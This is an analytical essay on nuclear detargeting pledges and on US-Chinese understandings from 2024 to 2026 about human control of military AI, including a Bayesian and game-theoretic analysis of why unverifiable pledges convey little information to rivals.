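Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have forgone nuclear weapons, and in return the five recognized nuclear states have promised to negotiate toward disarmament. The treaty's members, which numbered 187 in 2000, hold a review conference about every five years, where the five come under pressure to show progress.

On May 1, 2000, the French ambassador Hubert de La Fortelle presented a joint statement from the five powers to the conference in New York. The statement, published in the United Nations' *Letter dated 1 May 2000 from the representatives of France* (2000), has 23 paragraphs. In paragraph 10, the five stressed cooperation, mutual trust and international security, and declared that "none of our nuclear weapons are targeted at any State."

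This pledge was much broader than those of 1994 and 1998, which covered only strategic weapons. It covered every nuclear weapon and protected every country. For many of these weapons, it was trivially true, since a bomb in a storage bunker has no target. As before, the five did not define "targeted" or offer any way to check.

The five powers also described their forces without promising anything about the future. By contrast, Clinton and Yeltsin had said in 1994 that they would give orders by a certain date. A government that re-aimed its missiles on May 2, 2000 would have made paragraph 10 untrue, but could have argued that it broke no promise. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) obscures this distinction by reporting that the five had declared their weapons "would not be targeted at any country."

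Rebecca Johnson, who reported on the conference for the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, noticed that detargeting was the only new item in the statement. *Equivocal Commitments* (Johnson 2000) reports that delegates welcomed it as a confidence-building measure that would keep an accidental or unauthorized launch from destroying a city, although they knew that some missiles could be retargeted within minutes. The five had bargained for days over other paragraphs. China would not accept unconditional talks on banning the production of nuclear explosive material, and the paragraph on missile defense was also hard to settle. Johnson mentions no dispute over targeting, presumably because most of the five had already made similar pledges to one another.

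The non-nuclear states had asked for much more. Mexico introduced a paper for the New Agenda Coalition, seven countries that wanted faster disarmament. The coalition asked the five for an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals and, in the meantime, for de-alerting and the removal of warheads from missiles. The five used "unequivocal" twice in their statement but attached it to softer commitments. One was to the "ultimate goals" of abolishing nuclear weapons and agreeing on general disarmament, which would mean giving up ordinary weapons too.

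Johnson described the reception as mixed. Some delegates were relieved that the five could agree on anything, given their dispute over missile defense. Others thought the nuclear states were uniting to protect their privileges. RFE/RL (2000) reported that disarmament groups and non-nuclear countries said the statement did not go far enough. Its short report did not mention targeting.

If the five hoped paragraph 10 would help them keep avoiding the "unequivocal undertaking," it did not help much, because they had accepted the undertaking by the end of the conference. It may have helped them a little on the narrower question of readiness, where they could offer something new without taking any warheads off alert.

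### Threats to switch the targets back on

The detargeting pledge in paragraph 10 has lasted better than the commitments around it. In paragraph 11, the five powers promised to preserve and strengthen the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. They also looked forward to START III, which the United States and Russia never concluded. In paragraph 7, they welcomed Russia's ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty, but Russia revoked that ratification in 2023. Governments abandoned these commitments when they became inconvenient, which never happened with detargeting because it did not restrict what they could do.

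Russia did threaten to reverse detargeting. In 2007 the United States planned to put ten missile interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, which it said were meant to counter Iranian missiles. Kristensen recounted at the time that President Vladimir Putin and the commander of Russia's missile forces had suggested Russia might target the sites with nuclear weapons, and that European governments had called this unacceptable. In February 2008 Putin said, with Ukraine's president beside him, that Russia might have to aim missiles at Ukraine if it joined NATO and hosted parts of the system. None of the three countries had belonged to NATO when Yeltsin made his promise in Paris, but the declaration of 2000 covered all of them.

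Putin did not say that Russia was leaving that declaration. He described aiming missiles as a step Russia could take if the United States went ahead, which implied that Russia had not yet taken it. He could therefore threaten Poland while still claiming to observe the pledge.

Kristensen was more struck by the Europeans' shock than by the threats. He thought it showed a widespread and naive belief that the nuclear powers had stopped planning strikes on each other. Military planners give missile defenses high priority as targets because even a small system can disrupt a larger attack. His evidence was the American response to the defense of 64 interceptors that the Soviet Union built around Moscow in the late 1960s. The US Strategic Air Command planned to fire more than 100 Minuteman missiles, about a tenth of its land-based force, at the interceptors and their radars. Kristensen and two colleagues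 estimated that the plan used around 130 warheads with a combined yield of 115 megatons.

By the same reasoning, Russian planners would have added the Polish site to their war plan once it existed, whatever Putin said in public. Kristensen suspected they had already added the American interceptors in Alaska. He also thought Russia was less worried about its ability to strike the United States than about its ability to carry out limited strikes on Britain and France, because missiles headed there would fly over the Polish interceptors. If he was right, Russia was objecting to a system that might disrupt its plans for attacking two countries it had said it was not targeting. Having such plans would not have broken the pledge, which never covered them.

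Detargeting pledges arguably do some harm here, because a state can easily threaten to withdraw them. Putin's threat required no money, troops or new missiles, and no outsider could have found out whether he carried it out. It was also well suited to frightening people in countries that had no nuclear weapons of their own and had heard for years that nobody was aiming at them.

But a government doesn't need a pledge to make such a threat. In 1961, when there was no detargeting pledge to withdraw, Nikita Khrushchev warned that war would not spare Italy's orange groves or the Acropolis, because Italy and Greece hosted American bases. A threat that requires no action is also easy to discount. The United States signed agreements with the Czech Republic and Poland in the summer of 2008. That November Russia's new president, Dmitri Medvedev, made a more concrete threat to station short-range missiles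 in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory next to Poland, where satellites could have seen them. The Obama administration dropped the Polish and Czech sites in 2009, citing a new assessment of Iran's missiles as a main reason. It also wanted better relations with Moscow, so Russian pressure probably had some influence, but the talk of re-aiming was a small part of that pressure.

So the pledge supplied Putin with a convenient phrase and not much leverage. Events in 2022 point the same way.

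### Seven weeks in 2022

On January 3, 2022, the leaders of the five nuclear states issued a statement on preventing nuclear war (White House, *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members*, 2022). Its best-known line, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, was first agreed on by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The leaders also reaffirmed their earlier statements on detargeting and said that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted "at each other or at any other State." Ambassadors had signed the 2000 version, so the pledge now had more senior backing, but the leaders added no definition of detargeting and no way to check compliance.

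Russia and China have both claimed credit for the 2022 statement. The PIR Center's *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022), from a Russian think tank, reported that Russia had initiated it, and Russia's foreign ministry confirmed this. China said in its 2025 white paper that it had promoted the statement. The five powers had planned to present it at a review conference that month, but the pandemic delayed the conference. The statement came a week before Russia began talks with the United States and NATO on Russian demands for security guarantees, and the PIR Center thought the passage on avoiding military confrontation was especially relevant to those talks.

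Gittings (2022), in *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*, suggested another motive, that the five wanted better propaganda to counter the appeal of a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty had come into force a year earlier and had 59 full members by the time of the statement. All five nuclear states opposed it. This is a guess, but it fits how the five behaved in 2000, when they also faced demands for abolition and offered detargeting among other things.

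By 2022 the claim that Clinton had made at rallies for two years was routine diplomatic text, and hardly anyone discussed the sentence on targets. Former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn welcomed the statement and asked for stronger safeguards against mistaken or unauthorized use, but did not mention detargeting (Moniz and Nunn (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*). Gittings went through the new commitments in some detail but did not discuss detargeting either.

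Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24. Three days later Putin ordered the country's nuclear forces onto a "special mode of combat duty". Outsiders did not know exactly what this meant. The defense minister reported that command posts had taken on extra staff, and American officials said they saw no significant change in the forces.

The order did not break the January statement, since the leaders had said nothing about alert levels. The invasion is much harder to reconcile with their stated intention to seek diplomatic ways of avoiding military confrontations. The detargeting sentence didn't help Ukraine, because it applied only to nuclear weapons. Russia has attacked Ukrainian cities with many missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. In November 2024 it hit Dnipro with a new intermediate-range missile of this kind. The missile carried no nuclear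 warheads, so the strike stayed within the wording of the pledge, but people on the ground could not have known that until it arrived.

February 2022 was also the obvious time to withdraw the pledge, if threatening to do so would have had much effect. Putin wanted to keep NATO out of the war, and he could have announced that Russian missiles were again aimed at its capitals. Instead he issued an alert order, which rivals could at least partly observe. Perhaps he thought that a change of targets would not frighten governments that knew how little the settings mattered, or he may not have thought of it.

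### Where the pledges stand in 2026

None of the five seems to have renounced detargeting, even since New START expired in February 2026. That treaty limited American and Russian nuclear forces and provided for inspections, so its loss changed what each country could do and what it knew about the other. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, which had consequences that suspending a detargeting pledge would not have had.

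China repeats the pledges most often. In its April 2026 report, it listed its 1994 statement with Russia, its 1998 and 2009 statements with the United States, and the five-power declarations of 2000 and 2022. At the review conference on April 29, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department asked the five powers to "refrain from targeting nuclear weapons at any country" (Sun (2026), in *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*). Russia indirectly reaffirmed its promise to China in May. Britain described its practice in its 2025 draft. The last clear statements from the United States and France appear to date from 2022.

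On March 2, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would build more warheads and stop publishing figures on its arsenal, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026). The figures had been a form of reassurance that other countries could compare with their own estimates. France has not needed to withdraw paragraph 10, which never gave those countries anything to compare.

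The 2026 review conference ended on May 22 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes much of the deadlock to a sentence about Iran that the United States insisted on and Iran refused. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five for resisting serious disarmament talks. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* notes that the day before the conference ended, the drafters had removed every reference to New START, including a call for the United States and Russia to keep to its limits voluntarily. Detargeting does not seem to have been in dispute.

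The five powers have at least kept talking. They met in December 2024 to discuss their nuclear doctrines, and Britain chaired two more meetings in late 2025, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026).

The five also appear never to have formally accused one another of breaking the pledge, despite the war in Ukraine and many accusations about other treaties. An accuser would have to reveal how it knew what was in a rival's guidance computers, and the rival could deny the accusation.

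China could become able to launch its missiles on warning without breaking the pledge, since it could still say truthfully that they have no targets in peacetime. China says it normally keeps its nuclear forces at a moderate level of alert. The Pentagon reports that China is making progress toward being able to launch on warning and has tested firing several silo-based missiles in quick succession (Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*).

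In another statement to the 2026 conference, the Chinese government said that the five "should not list any country as a target of nuclear strikes." Read literally, this goes further than any detargeting pledge, because target lists are part of war plans. American planners could not comply without discarding their plans for Russia and China. China would have trouble complying too. It promises a "resolute counterstrike" against anyone who attacks it with nuclear weapons, so its officers must have some idea of which targets they would strike.

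## US-Chinese pledges on human control of military AI, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, American officials have announced three understandings with China on AI that resemble the detargeting pledges. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached the first in Lima on November 16, 2024. In the White House's wording, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made this statement before.

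Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the pledge an important first step toward dealing with a long-term strategic risk. He also said that neither country was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, so as far as he knew, the pledge didn't require either government to change its plans. The 1998 detargeting pledge had a similar weakness, because American missiles already had no targets in peacetime when Clinton offered it.

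### What China refused in Seoul

Two months before Lima, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action". It included a broader version of the promise, to keep people in control of all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. The White House had already disclosed that China would not commit to leaving such decisions to humans.

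The United States had already tried to get other countries to make this promise. Together with Britain and France, it had committed to human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In February 2023 it included that commitment in a declaration on military AI for other countries to endorse, but by November it had removed it. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's ambassador for arms control, explained that the subject needed much more discussion and that she did not want it to become a stumbling block (Breaking Defense, *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China*, 2023). By then 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration, but China had not.

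Experts had expected it to be easy to agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to that. When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, some observers hoped for a joint statement on the subject, but the leaders announced only that their experts would discuss the risks of AI. Those talks began in Geneva in May 2024, according to CGAIG, an AI governance center at Fudan University in Shanghai.

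China probably changed its mind between Seoul and Lima partly because of who was asking. In Lima, Xi could make the promise as Biden's equal instead of joining a list of 60 countries. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said in 2023 that China's diplomacy on military AI aimed mainly at countering American efforts to set the standards. He added that China often resisted endorsing "responsible" practices because it considered the word politically charged.

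The Lima statement is also narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Seoul text covers all actions concerning their use. Read broadly, those actions include interpreting radar data, preparing options for a leader and passing on the order. China has been working toward the ability to launch on warning, and AI could help it interpret warnings quickly. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has called a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and said both countries should also consider the benefits. It wants them to agree on red lines instead. The Lima statement comes close to being such a line, but it leaves AI unrestricted in most of the command system.

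### Did the Washington summit produce an agreement?

The next public sign of government talks on AI came in May 2026, eighteen months after Lima and under a different American president. After Donald Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry confirmed that he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

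Xi then came to Washington in September. He said the two presidents had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". But Trump had posted on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed new guardrails.

Accounts differ on whether the summit produced an AI agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that it had ended without a formal one. The next morning, Berkowitz reported the opposite in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Timing explains most of the difference. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026),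 late on Friday, September 25, more than five hours after Kelly and colleagues last updated their article. China's State Council published a matching text on Saturday.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts. Each announces a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differ slightly. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence" or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

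The two governments did agree, and both put the agreement in writing, but they do not seem to have signed a joint document. Kelly and colleagues were right that there was no formal agreement, but their readers could easily have concluded that there was no agreement at all.

Neither text contains a promise about who makes military decisions. The Washington understanding is about telling the other side when something has gone wrong. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had proposed an alert system before the summit for AI incidents that count as national security threats. The fact sheet doesn't define an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what each government would have to tell the other.

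The AI channel, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, could fail in a crisis. The American and Chinese presidents did not talk promptly after the Belgrade bombing of 1999, despite the telephone line between them. If a Chinese hospital system went down and officials suspected an American AI agent, they might not want to believe an explanation from Washington, or even answer the phone.

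Washington also limited the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had handled much of the AI diplomacy with China, made the claim about military decisions two months later, in a speech in New York on November 10. He said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

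Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Pacific governments. The next day Bessent told CNBC he thought they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later he said both sides agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, and he listed this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

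Bessent's wording shifted, and the differences affect what the promise covers. If people must be involved in every military decision an AI makes, the promise covers a drone that picks its own target, and it might also cover the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles. If it covers only major actions, it probably leaves both of those out. If a person only has to be involved in launching an operation, AI could choose the targets after that. Bessent was speaking on television and may not have weighed each phrase, but nobody has published a text that would settle what he meant.

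The Chinese accounts, by contrast, present human control of AI as Xi's own view, and neither mentions military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it always remains under human control. The longer Chinese-language report, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation in fields such as farm products, energy and super intelligence. The agreement that both reports describe is an action plan for the relationship in general.

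The leaders also left the promise out of the declaration on nuclear war that they issued with Putin the same day. A sentence on human control of nuclear weapons would have fitted naturally there and would have extended the promise to Russia. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarizes the contents as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, with no mention of AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported that the three leaders promised to talk about nuclear risks but set no timetable.

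Trump and Xi may have agreed on exactly what Bessent described, and China may have preferred not to publicize it. China does not appear to have denied his account. But the White House had already announced two points of agreement that Chinese statements did not affirm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). After the May summit, it said that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea.

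Most likely, the presidents talked about human control, Xi said something close to what Xinhua published, and Bessent presented this as an agreement about military decisions. Bessent's phrase "when it says that both sides agree" could refer to a document, but it could just as well be loose speech. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and could put the understanding in writing then.

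### The five questions

| | Lima, 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What physically changes? | Nothing known | The governments have to set up a channel | Nothing known |
| Who can check it? | Nobody outside | Each side can see whether the channel works, but not what the other leaves out | Nobody outside |
| How long does it take to undo? | Unknown, since it depends on how a country has built its command system | No time at all, because a government can simply stay silent | Perhaps seconds, where human approval is a software setting |
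| What does it cost? | Little, since neither country had plans to automate the decision | Some embarrassment for the side that reports an incident | A lot or almost nothing, depending on what "major" means |
| What can leaders claim at home? | That people control nuclear weapons | That there is a hotline for AI emergencies | That AI will not start a war |

The Shenzhen understanding could restrict the two militaries the most, because both want weapons that act faster than people can, but it also has the least in writing. The Lima pledge restricts them less, but it has an official text, and its subject is narrow enough that a clear violation is at least imaginable. A government would break it by connecting a launch system to software that could fire without a person's order.

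Washington does best on the first two questions, since each government can check whether the other answers its calls. It is much harder to know whether the other side reports its accidents. Satellites can detect a missile launch that a rival failed to announce, but they can't detect an AI model misbehaving inside a laboratory.

### What counts as human control?

In a nuclear launch, sensors detect a possible attack, officers judge whether it is real, staff prepare options, a leader chooses one, a network transmits the order, and crews carry it out. The Lima statement deals with the leader's choice. If AI took over the work before that choice, a president could receive a warning, a confidence estimate and a recommended response all generated by software, and have less than ten minutes to decide. If he agreed within seconds, a human would still have made the decision, so the statement would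 formally have been observed.

Whether a person has useful control over a decision to use nuclear weapons depends on how much time he has and what else he can consult. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles and partly because he had a second source of information, ground radars, which had detected nothing.

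An American Patriot crew had less information in March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. Their computer classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They shot it down and killed both airmen. That engagement would pass the test Bessent described, because people took part in it.

AI might also improve human control. Software that matched radar tracks against launch notices might have ended the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 in its first minute. A rule against all AI in warning systems would forbid such software, which is a fair argument for the Lima statement's narrow wording. But the same software could also make a false alarm more convincing, and a promise about only the final decision allows both uses.

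A person can also hold the final decision in name while a machine does most of the deciding. Russia's Perimeter system, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s, is an example. By most accounts, leaders can switch it on in a crisis. If it then detects nuclear explosions on Russian soil and loses contact with the high command, it passes the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. They would still have to act, but with little information beyond what the system gave them.

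The two governments each use their own loose definitions. Breaking Defense noted that China has tended to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off. Under that definition, a swarm of drones that chose its own targets would not be autonomous as long as it had an off switch. The Pentagon's policy, which it overhauled in early 2023, requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. A commander may satisfy it without approving every shot, by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds targets by itself. Both governments could therefore promise that humans will be involved and keep building what they were already building.

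Outsiders would have trouble telling whether an officer studies each recommendation or approves all of them, because the control room looks the same either way. An inspector would need records of how long officers took to decide and how often they refused, and no military has offered those to a rival. Many weapons can also work with or without human approval. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, for instance, can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew sets it to automatic. Human control of such a weapon is a setting that the crew can change about as quickly as a missile's peacetime target.

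Nuclear command is probably harder to change quickly than conventional weapons are. Both countries have built their launch procedures around people, and engineers would need months or years to replace them, not seconds. The Lima pledge is therefore somewhat harder to reverse than detargeting, though because of the existing equipment rather than the promise itself.

### The case for the pledges, and the case against

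The strongest point in the pledges' favor is that China took a position in Lima that it had refused to take two months earlier. A country that has publicly said people must control nuclear decisions will find it harder to argue the opposite later. An officer who wanted to automate a launch would also have to argue against his own president's stated position. This effect may be small, but Russian politicians cited the 1994 detargeting pledge when they objected to American targeting proposals, even though they misunderstood the pledge.

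It also makes sense to make such promises early. Neither country has an automated launch system today, so neither has to give anything up. If one of them built such a system, its rival might feel pressure to do the same, because a leader who expects an instant attack wants to be able to respond instantly. Agreeing beforehand is easier than dismantling the systems afterwards. On this view, the Lima statement was worth making when it was because, as Sullivan remarked, the danger was not imminent.

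The pledges may also help keep talks going. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe but also see AI as a means of competing, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Smaller steps are more realistic. The September summit created working groups that analysts thought could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications. This may be the more useful result, since a collision at sea between uncrewed vessels is more likely than an AI-ordered nuclear strike.

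It is harder to show that the Lima statement led to any of this. The Geneva talks had started before it, and the next agreement to talk came a year and a half later. By then Biden had left office, AI had become far more capable, and industry leaders were warning of catastrophe. Those changes would explain the renewed interest without the Lima statement. The Washington texts, as quoted in the press, do not mention it.

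Critics can also point out that the pledges don't cover the most worrying dangers. A leader who used nuclear weapons because of a faulty warning system would still comply with the Lima pledge. So would a government that let AI rank targets, predict the enemy's next move and draft the order. Biden and Xi could agree so readily on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons because neither wanted to give it up, and their successors are unlikely to want to. The pressure to automate is greater in the steps around that decision, where saving minutes might matter in a war.

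The pledges may serve as cover, though there is much less evidence of this than in Clinton's case. Bessent advertised an agreement that no published text confirms. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump was rejecting global regulation of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). An administration that opposes guardrails can use a promise that sounds like a guardrail but constrains nobody. But Clinton repeated his line about missiles for years, and Bessent's interview is two weeks old. Trump has also mostly argued for beating China, not for trusting it. Xi repeats the phrase "under human control" more often and benefits in a different way, because it makes China look like the more careful power without committing it to anything specific.

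### Conduct since the pledges

Neither country has visibly slowed its military use of AI. The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. The plan does not conflict with the narrower versions of what Bessent described, because creating a headquarters is not a military operation. The broadest version, that humans must be involved in any military decision an AI makes, would be hard to apply to drones that choose targets on their own when an enemy jams their radio links.

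China is developing uncrewed weapons too. Its 2019 defense white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon, and at a parade in Beijing in September 2025 its forces displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large uncrewed submarines. A parade doesn't reveal how autonomous these machines are. American analysts faced the same difficulty in 1998, when they could count China's missiles but not determine their targets.

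The technological rivalry has also continued. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. He insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military use. He may be right, but Chinese generals who are told that their country must stay behind in AI have little reason to accept limits on the systems they have.

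At the United Nations, both governments have supported human control in general while avoiding strict rules. In 2023 the General Assembly voted 164 to 5, with eight abstentions, for a resolution asking the secretary-general to collect views on autonomous weapons. The United States voted for it and China abstained, although China had earlier said it supported a legal instrument. Catherine Connolly of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said China disagreed with parts of the text on characteristics and definitions. Both countries have preferred the talks in Geneva, where any government can block a decision. By 2023 those talks had been deadlocked for a decade, and the United States was promoting voluntary norms instead of a binding ban.

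Before the Lima meeting, American officials said every country should promise to keep autonomous systems away from nuclear launch decisions. China told the UN that nuclear weapons should never be used in war and that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but experts told GZERO Media that it avoided saying so directly about nuclear launches. At Lima, China joined the United States in affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It has not made the broader US promise, which also covers the machines that inform and carry out that decision.

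## What an unverifiable pledge can tell a rival

Suppose a government does not know whether a rival is benign, meaning it would keep the peace if others did, or hostile, meaning it would attack if it saw a good chance. The rival then promises not to aim its missiles at the government's cities, and nobody can check whether it keeps the promise. How far the government should revise its opinion depends mostly on how likely a hostile state would be to make the same promise.

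### Putting numbers on a promise

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. For a pledge, it reads:

P(benign | pledge) = P(pledge | benign) × P(benign) ÷ [P(pledge | benign) × P(benign) + P(pledge | hostile) × P(hostile)]

P(benign) is the government's estimate before it hears the pledge, and P(benign | pledge) is its estimate afterwards. P(pledge | benign) is the chance that a benign state would make the pledge, and P(pledge | hostile) is the chance that a hostile one would.

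In an example with invented numbers, a government thinks its rival is 50% likely to be benign. It believes that 95% of benign states and 90% of hostile ones would make such a pledge, because either kind gives up very little by pledging. Out of 100 benign states and 100 hostile ones, 185 would pledge, and 95 of those would be benign. The pledge therefore raises the government's estimate from 50% to about 51%.

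| What the rival does | Benign states that would do this | Hostile states that would do this | Chance that the rival is benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the pledge | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Refuses the pledge | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| Takes a costly step | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Declines the costly step | 20% | 80% | 20% |

Refusing to make a pledge changes a rival's estimate of the other side's intentions much more than making one does, but refusals are rare. A step that requires a real sacrifice changes the estimate a lot, whether the other side takes it or refuses.

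Repeating the pledge doesn't help much. A government that started at 50% would have to hear 26 such pledges to reach 80%, even if each one were independent evidence. A hostile state that has lied once can repeat the lie without losing anything, so China and Russia probably learned little from renewing their 1994 pledge.

The result also depends on the starting point. A government that began at 10% would still be below 11% after the pledge and would reach only 31% after the costly step.

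A refusal is also easy to misread. China refused detargeting in 1997 because it was holding out for a no-first-use promise, and a benign state might well have done the same. An American official who applied the 33% in the table to China would have been too pessimistic.

### What makes a signal hard to fake

The costly step is informative only if it would deter most hostile states but not most benign ones. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to send such a signal. They can tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them only if they later go back on their word, for example by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive right away, such as mobilizing troops. In Fearon's game-theoretic model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

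Another political scientist, Quek, later added two more kinds of cost. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest explain all four and ask whether the United States could use them to reassure rivals about powerful AI. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests AI examples for each kind of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Military example | AI example from CSET |
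|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public vow | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base in an ally's country | Keeping accounts of the AI chips in data centers |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover some of the cost | Bomb shelters, which pay off if war comes | Investing in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

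Detargeting barely fits any of these, since it was cheap to do, cheap to maintain and impossible to check.

Fearon's examples are mostly about leaders who want to look willing to fight. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) deals with leaders who want to look peaceful. In models of this kind, each of two states chooses whether to cooperate. A trustworthy state most wants both to cooperate, while an untrustworthy one would rather cheat a partner who cooperates. Neither state knows which kind it is facing, and the worst outcome for either is to cooperate and be cheated.

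In Kydd's model, two states can learn about each other by meeting twice, first over something minor and then over something important. An untrustworthy state might behave well the first time to set up a bigger betrayal. If the first stakes are very small, it can do this easily, so its good behavior is weak evidence that it can be trusted. If they are very large, even a trustworthy state may not dare to cooperate. Kydd's central result is that reassurance can work when trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He used the model to discuss Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested predictions of the model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for them.

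In Kydd's terms, the stakes in detargeting were too small, because a state that can re-aim its missiles in ten seconds risks little by leaving them unaimed.

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) argues that earlier models made reassurance look too easy. A hostile state whose power is growing has a strong reason to behave well until it is stronger. If 60% of hostile states therefore took the step in the example, instead of 20%, the step would raise the estimate only to 57%. A peaceful country may also avoid the step, because giving up weapons may leave it open to attack by someone else. If only 40% of benign states took the step, against 20% of hostile ones, the estimate would rise to 67%. Yoder still thinks reassurance is possible, but harder than showing resolve.

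### When cheap talk is believable

If two pilots are flying toward each other and one radios that he is turning right, the other can believe him, because neither wants a collision. Game theorists have found that a statement that requires no effort or sacrifice can be informative when the speaker and the listener want some of the same things.

This is partly true of detargeting. No government wants one of its missiles to destroy a foreign city by accident, if only because the other side might retaliate. So when the Pentagon said in 1994 that its Minuteman missiles were set to ocean targets, Russia had some reason to believe it even without inspections. But a hostile United States would have wanted to avoid accidents just as much, so Russia could learn something about the missiles from the pledge but nothing about American intentions. The argument is weaker for Russia's own pledge. If Blair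 was right, Russia's equipment would have sent a missile launched by accident to its wartime target, so Russian officers gave less weight to avoiding that accident.

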